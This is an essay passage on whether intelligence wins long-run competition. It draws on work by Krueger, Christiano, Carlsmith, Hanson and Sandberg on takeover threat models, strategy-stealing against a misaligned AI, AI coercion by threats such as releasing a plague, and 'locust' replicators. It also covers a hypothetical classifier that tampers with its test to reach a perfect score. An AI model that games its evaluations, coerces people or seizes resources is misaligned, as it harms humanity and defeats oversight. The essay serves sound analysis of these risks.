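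Krueger's example is a program that learns to label data as accurately as possible. Suppose it sorts photographs of cats and dogs, some too blurred for any program to get them all right. It could still score 100% by tampering with the test so that every photograph showed a cat. An agent whose goal was a high score would do this if it could. In his experience, ordinary learning programs don't, even when they have the opportunity. Under a strong version of the thesis, they would start tampering if they had enough capacity and were under enough pressure to improve.

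Krueger suspects that the strong version is wrong. He compares self-improvement to adding 1 in the ordinal numbers, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. Someone who starts at 0 and keeps adding 1 never reaches ω, the first infinite ordinal. Similarly, an AI might keep improving by its own standards and never adopt a way of reasoning that doesn't count as better by those standards. A winner like this could keep getting better at what it does forever and still have the same blind spots.

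Donald Hobson replied with an example in which one flaw disappears and another stays. If an AI that only ever cares about the next hour builds a successor, the successor will care about one particular hour, the first after its creation, because that was the hour its maker cared about. Ages later, the successor might have taken over the universe and be putting all its resources into time travel and worrying that its clock is wrong. Krueger agreed that some kinds of irrationality would disappear and others would stay, but added that an AI that never plans beyond its current decision probably wouldn't build a successor at all, except by accident.

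Other replies disputed where the rationality would come from. Shah thought the thesis was true only of systems that already pursue goals, and gave Google Maps as an example of a useful program that doesn't. He and Steven Byrnes expected people to build goal-pursuing systems on purpose, because such systems are good at getting people what they want. Abram Demski thought even a 1% chance that the thesis is true should affect how people act. He also pointed out that if one AI never became an agent, somebody could still use the same technology to build an agent.

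These are good reasons to expect rational AI while people are around, but they don't apply after an early victory. If the winner has killed everyone, nobody is left to build a more rational system, so any improvement has to come from the winner itself.

Some evidence suggests that a system can gain abilities its designers left out. OpenAI trained a simulated robot whose controller had no memory, and the researchers believed that the robot sometimes stored information in the position of its arms. But the robot learned this during training that people had set up, and a way to remember things is much less than general intelligence.

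Krueger thought that mutation and selection might push AI systems across boundaries that they can't cross through self-improvement. Life got from microbes to people this way, but the process requires copying errors, and machines can avoid nearly all of them. If a machine keeps three copies of its instructions and uses the majority value for each bit, a one-in-a-million chance of error per bit falls to about three in a trillion. Selection also favors whatever spreads, which need not be intelligence. Cyanobacteria, for example, haven't evolved brains in the more than two billion years since they changed the atmosphere.

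### Rivals from elsewhere

Even if nothing on Earth can challenge the winner, aliens might. Forethought guesses that if all life on Earth died out, there would still be about a 50% chance that aliens eventually settled this part of the universe. Combined with an even chance that another species replaces humans, this leaves about a 25% chance that nobody ever settles it. Carlsmith is more doubtful about aliens in his talk *Can goodness compete?* (2025). He thinks the simplest explanation for why we haven't seen any is that life is extremely rare, so there may be none close enough to matter.

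Even much smarter aliens might find an established winner hard to remove. In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg (2018) assumes that nobody can profitably seize resources that someone else has claimed. A civilization that can turn matter into energy can threaten to burn everything it owns before an invader gets it, so an invader that only wants resources would lose by attacking. This protects a winner that can detect an invasion and carry out the threat. A mindless replicator might do neither, and losing the resources wouldn't deter an invader that wanted to stop the replicator from spreading.

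A winner can also be very good at beating its current rivals but bad at beating others. Carlsmith points out that competitiveness doesn't form a simple ranking, since a shark beats a gorilla in the water but loses to it on land. A replicator that succeeded because it suited today's Earth would change that environment by eating everything, and might then lose to a competitor it could previously have beaten.

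### When there is nothing left to invent

In the fourth sequel, a smarter rival arrives or survives but can't do much with its intelligence. A civilization reaches what Forethought calls "technological maturity" when it has discovered essentially everything it could. After that, no new invention can upset the balance of power. If defenders also have a strong advantage over attackers, the balance could last indefinitely.

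Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* argues that the first country or company to take the unclaimed resources of the solar system could get perhaps a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. It could then outgrow everyone else without fighting them, which would turn a temporary lead in technology into a permanent lead in resources.

Sandberg's formula for the speed of space probes shows how a physical limit reduces the value of being clever. Suppose a civilization turns a fraction f of its available mass into probes and converts the rest into energy to launch them, with no losses. The probes then travel at

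v = c × √(1 − f²)

where c is the speed of light. If half the mass goes into energy, the probes reach 87% of the speed of light. If 90% does, they reach 99.5%. No design can gain more than the last half a percent, however intelligent the designer is.

Mature technology wouldn't by itself remove the advantage of intelligence. The rules and pieces of chess haven't changed for centuries, and the chess engine Leela still beats grandmasters. Two civilizations with identical machines could differ greatly in how well they use them. Their shares of control would stay fixed only if both used the machines almost perfectly, as two careful people play tic-tac-toe, or if defense were so easy that skill made no difference.

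### Stealing a smarter rival's strategy

A leader might also keep its share by doing whatever its rivals do. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) considers a world where people control 99% of all resources and an AI with different goals controls 1%. He asks whether people can expect to keep 99% of the influence over the distant future.

An argument by Jessica Taylor implies that if people start with 99% of the resources and an AI has the rest, people can keep 99% of the influence. Suppose the people are divided into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each should end up with as much influence as the AI, which gives people 99% in total. The groups are equally effective under the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run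 future, a group of people with similar resources has a corresponding strategy that gains about as much influence, which they can later use for whatever they decide they want. For instance, if the AI can make money by building factories, so can they.

Wei Dai objected that a smarter AI might follow a long-term strategy that people couldn't observe or understand, and so couldn't copy. Christiano answered that people wouldn't need to copy it literally, because their own AI systems would search for good strategies in the same way as the hostile AI and find equally good ones. This answer requires people to have AI that is as capable as the hostile AI and works for them. Christiano considers the lack of such AI the most important way the assumption could fail.

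The assumption therefore protects a leader only if it can match its rivals' intelligence, using tools if necessary. If an AI started with 1% of all resources and its resources grew just one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's, it would have as much as everyone else combined after about 460 years. But if growth rates differed only until technology matured, the leader could keep most of its lead. With a gap of ten percentage points a year that closed after 20 years, the AI's share would rise from 1% to about 7% and stay there.

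Christiano also lists failures that have little to do with intelligence. An AI that doesn't need a living planet could threaten to release a plague, and people couldn't make the same threat. A group with 1% of the world's resources could threaten to destroy everything unless it got half. If an AI with 1% of the resources spent all of them on influencing the future while people spent only a tenth of theirs, it could end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. These advantages would be just as useful to a rather stupid competitor that had few needs and didn't mind taking risks.

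Christiano concludes that the assumption isn't really true but is close enough that people can basically act as if it were. Twenty-three readers posted a probability that he was right, and their median was 28%. Shah thought that people who held 99% of resources, had AI they could trust and didn't fight each other would probably keep their share, but he wondered how they would get into that position. Christiano also notes that a large majority can stop a dangerous minority instead of copying it. A less intelligent winner could do the same if it recognized the danger while it was still much stronger.

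### Locusts

Carlsmith looks for goals that give an agent an advantage its rivals wouldn't want to copy. He begins with two agents competing to settle the universe, one that wants to fill it with happiness and one that wants to fill it with paperclips. They can behave identically until all the resources have owners, so neither goal is a handicap. If racing wastes resources, both would prefer to slow down, and they can try to make a deal.

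He then imagines "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. When locusts reach a new galaxy, they might burn most of it to travel 1% faster to the next one. An agent that wanted to use the galaxy for something else could copy them only by destroying the resources it needed. It also couldn't offer them a deal to slow down, because they like burning resources.

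Locusts don't have to be less intelligent than their rivals. At the talk, an audience member asked whether they would need to be intelligent at all. Carlsmith said they would have to build spaceships and solve new problems, especially against clever opponents, but he accepted that a mindless blight could succeed in some environments. The questioner suggested a mixed case, in which a superintelligence releases a simple blight in each galaxy it reaches because that is the most efficient way to consume the galaxy.

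Another possible advantage on Carlsmith's list is being less reflective or less cautious. Such agents might win because they act while others are still thinking, even though they make mistakes by their own standards. A commenter on the talk made the same point about space probes, saying that a race to launch them could penalize anyone who stopped to reflect.

The size of the locusts' advantage is uncertain, because it depends on whether burning a galaxy makes travel noticeably faster and whether locusts can take star systems that others have already settled. The same commenter gave about an 80% chance that defenders would mostly have the advantage in space, and concluded that ignoring the threat of locusts would reduce the future's value by about 20%. Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people make such claims about space warfare.

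### Selection for speed

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson shows how competition could produce something like locusts even if nobody set out to create them. In his model, colonists land at an "oasis", such as a star, build up resources there, and launch "seeds" towards other oases. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty oasis, so it belongs to whoever arrives first. Colonists differ in their behavior, and their descendants inherit the differences.

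Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each colony at the frontier launches 1,000 seeds and one in 100 founds a new colony, so every colony has ten successors. Another lineage puts ten times the resources into each seed to make it faster. It launches only 100 seeds and has one successor, but that successor arrives earlier. After enough generations, this lineage is alone at the frontier. Whenever a colony has more than one successor, its lineage can get ahead by launching fewer, faster seeds. Hanson concludes that at the very front, an average of one seed per colony survives.

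Colonists at the front would also devote enormous resources to making their seeds tougher. If the danger per light-year is constant and only one seed in a trillion survives the journey, halving the danger lets one in a million survive. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson adds that colonists who travel too slowly, stay too long or choose not to replicate become outnumbered. He says the winners may send increasingly risky probes on increasingly long journeys.

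Under fairly general conditions, Hanson's colonists wait to launch any seeds until growth at their current oasis starts to slow, because staying lets them send more and better ones. As empty oases become scarce, they put more resources into finding out which ones are still unoccupied. The model also allows for untouched oases and vast unused resources far behind the frontier, where slower competitors might survive.

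Hanson's result depends on assumptions under which intelligence has little effect. He assumes that technology no longer changes, and that colonists are varied and independent enough for selection to work over many generations. Sandberg questions whether there would be that many generations. If a civilization can send probes directly from its home system to distant galaxies, everything reachable may have an owner within a few generations, too few for selection to change behavior much. Hanson (2008) later stressed that the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, so an agreement made before the colonists spread out might prevent the race.

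### Does a space race reward intelligence or haste?

Before everyone knows the best plan, a more intelligent group can beat one with far more resources. In Sandberg's example, one group has 80% of a solar system's resources and heads straight for a target 200 light-years away at 83% of the speed of light, arriving after 240 years. Its rival has the other 20% and can reach only 55% of the speed of light, so going directly would take 361 years. But if the rival first settles nearby systems and uses their resources for a faster launch, it can arrive after 214 years. To arrive first, it must spend between 7 and 40 years gathering resources.

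Sandberg calls the first group's choice a major strategic mistake, since it could have claimed the nearby systems itself. If both groups know the best design and the best plan, and each can see what the other is doing, the one with more resources wins because it sends the same probes to the same places faster. Once both reach the highest speed that dust and radiation allow, neither has an advantage, and a group might launch risky probes as a gamble.

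Once a design is known, spending more time thinking also puts a group behind its rivals. If two groups launch identical probes and one deliberates for ten years first, its probes arrive ten years later everywhere. Research during those ten years can make up for the delay if it produces faster probes, and the improvement needed shrinks with distance. For probes that travel near the speed of light, it is about 1% for a target 1,000 light-years away and one part in 100 million for a target a billion light-years away. The group that launches first therefore tends to win nearby targets but lose distant ones to a group that spent longer on research, although whoever takes the nearby resources can use them for the longer journeys.

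The race also can't go on forever, because the universe is expanding and nothing launched from here can ever reach galaxies that are now more than about 16 billion light-years away. If there were always more space to claim, the locusts' tiny advantage in speed would eventually win them almost everything, but the finite distance limits how far ahead they can get. If carrying plans for something other than expansion slows a probe by one part in a billion, it is only ten years behind after 10 billion light-years. That delay may matter less than whether the probe happens to hit dust.

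Once the design is settled, the outcome of a space race depends mostly on resources and an early start. A simple machine that follows a good plan could do as well as a much more intelligent one until something happens that the plan didn't cover.

### What is the limit worth to those who never reach it?

A later victory for intelligence would not help people already killed by a less intelligent system. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a mindless replicator destroys humanity this century. The danger to people alive today is the same whether the chance that something smarter would then replace it within 100 million years is 1% or 99%. People deciding which threats to guard against need to know which could come first and how hard each would be to stop, and they can't learn either from the claim that intelligence wins in the long run.

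It matters more to someone who cares what eventually fills the universe. Forethought roughly estimates that preventing human extinction is worth about 75% less to the distant future if another, equally good civilization would probably replace ours. But the long-run claim gives no reason to think the replacement would be good. The claim is only that whatever ends up in control will be intelligent, and both Carlsmith's paperclip-maker and the agent that wants to fill the universe with happiness are intelligent.
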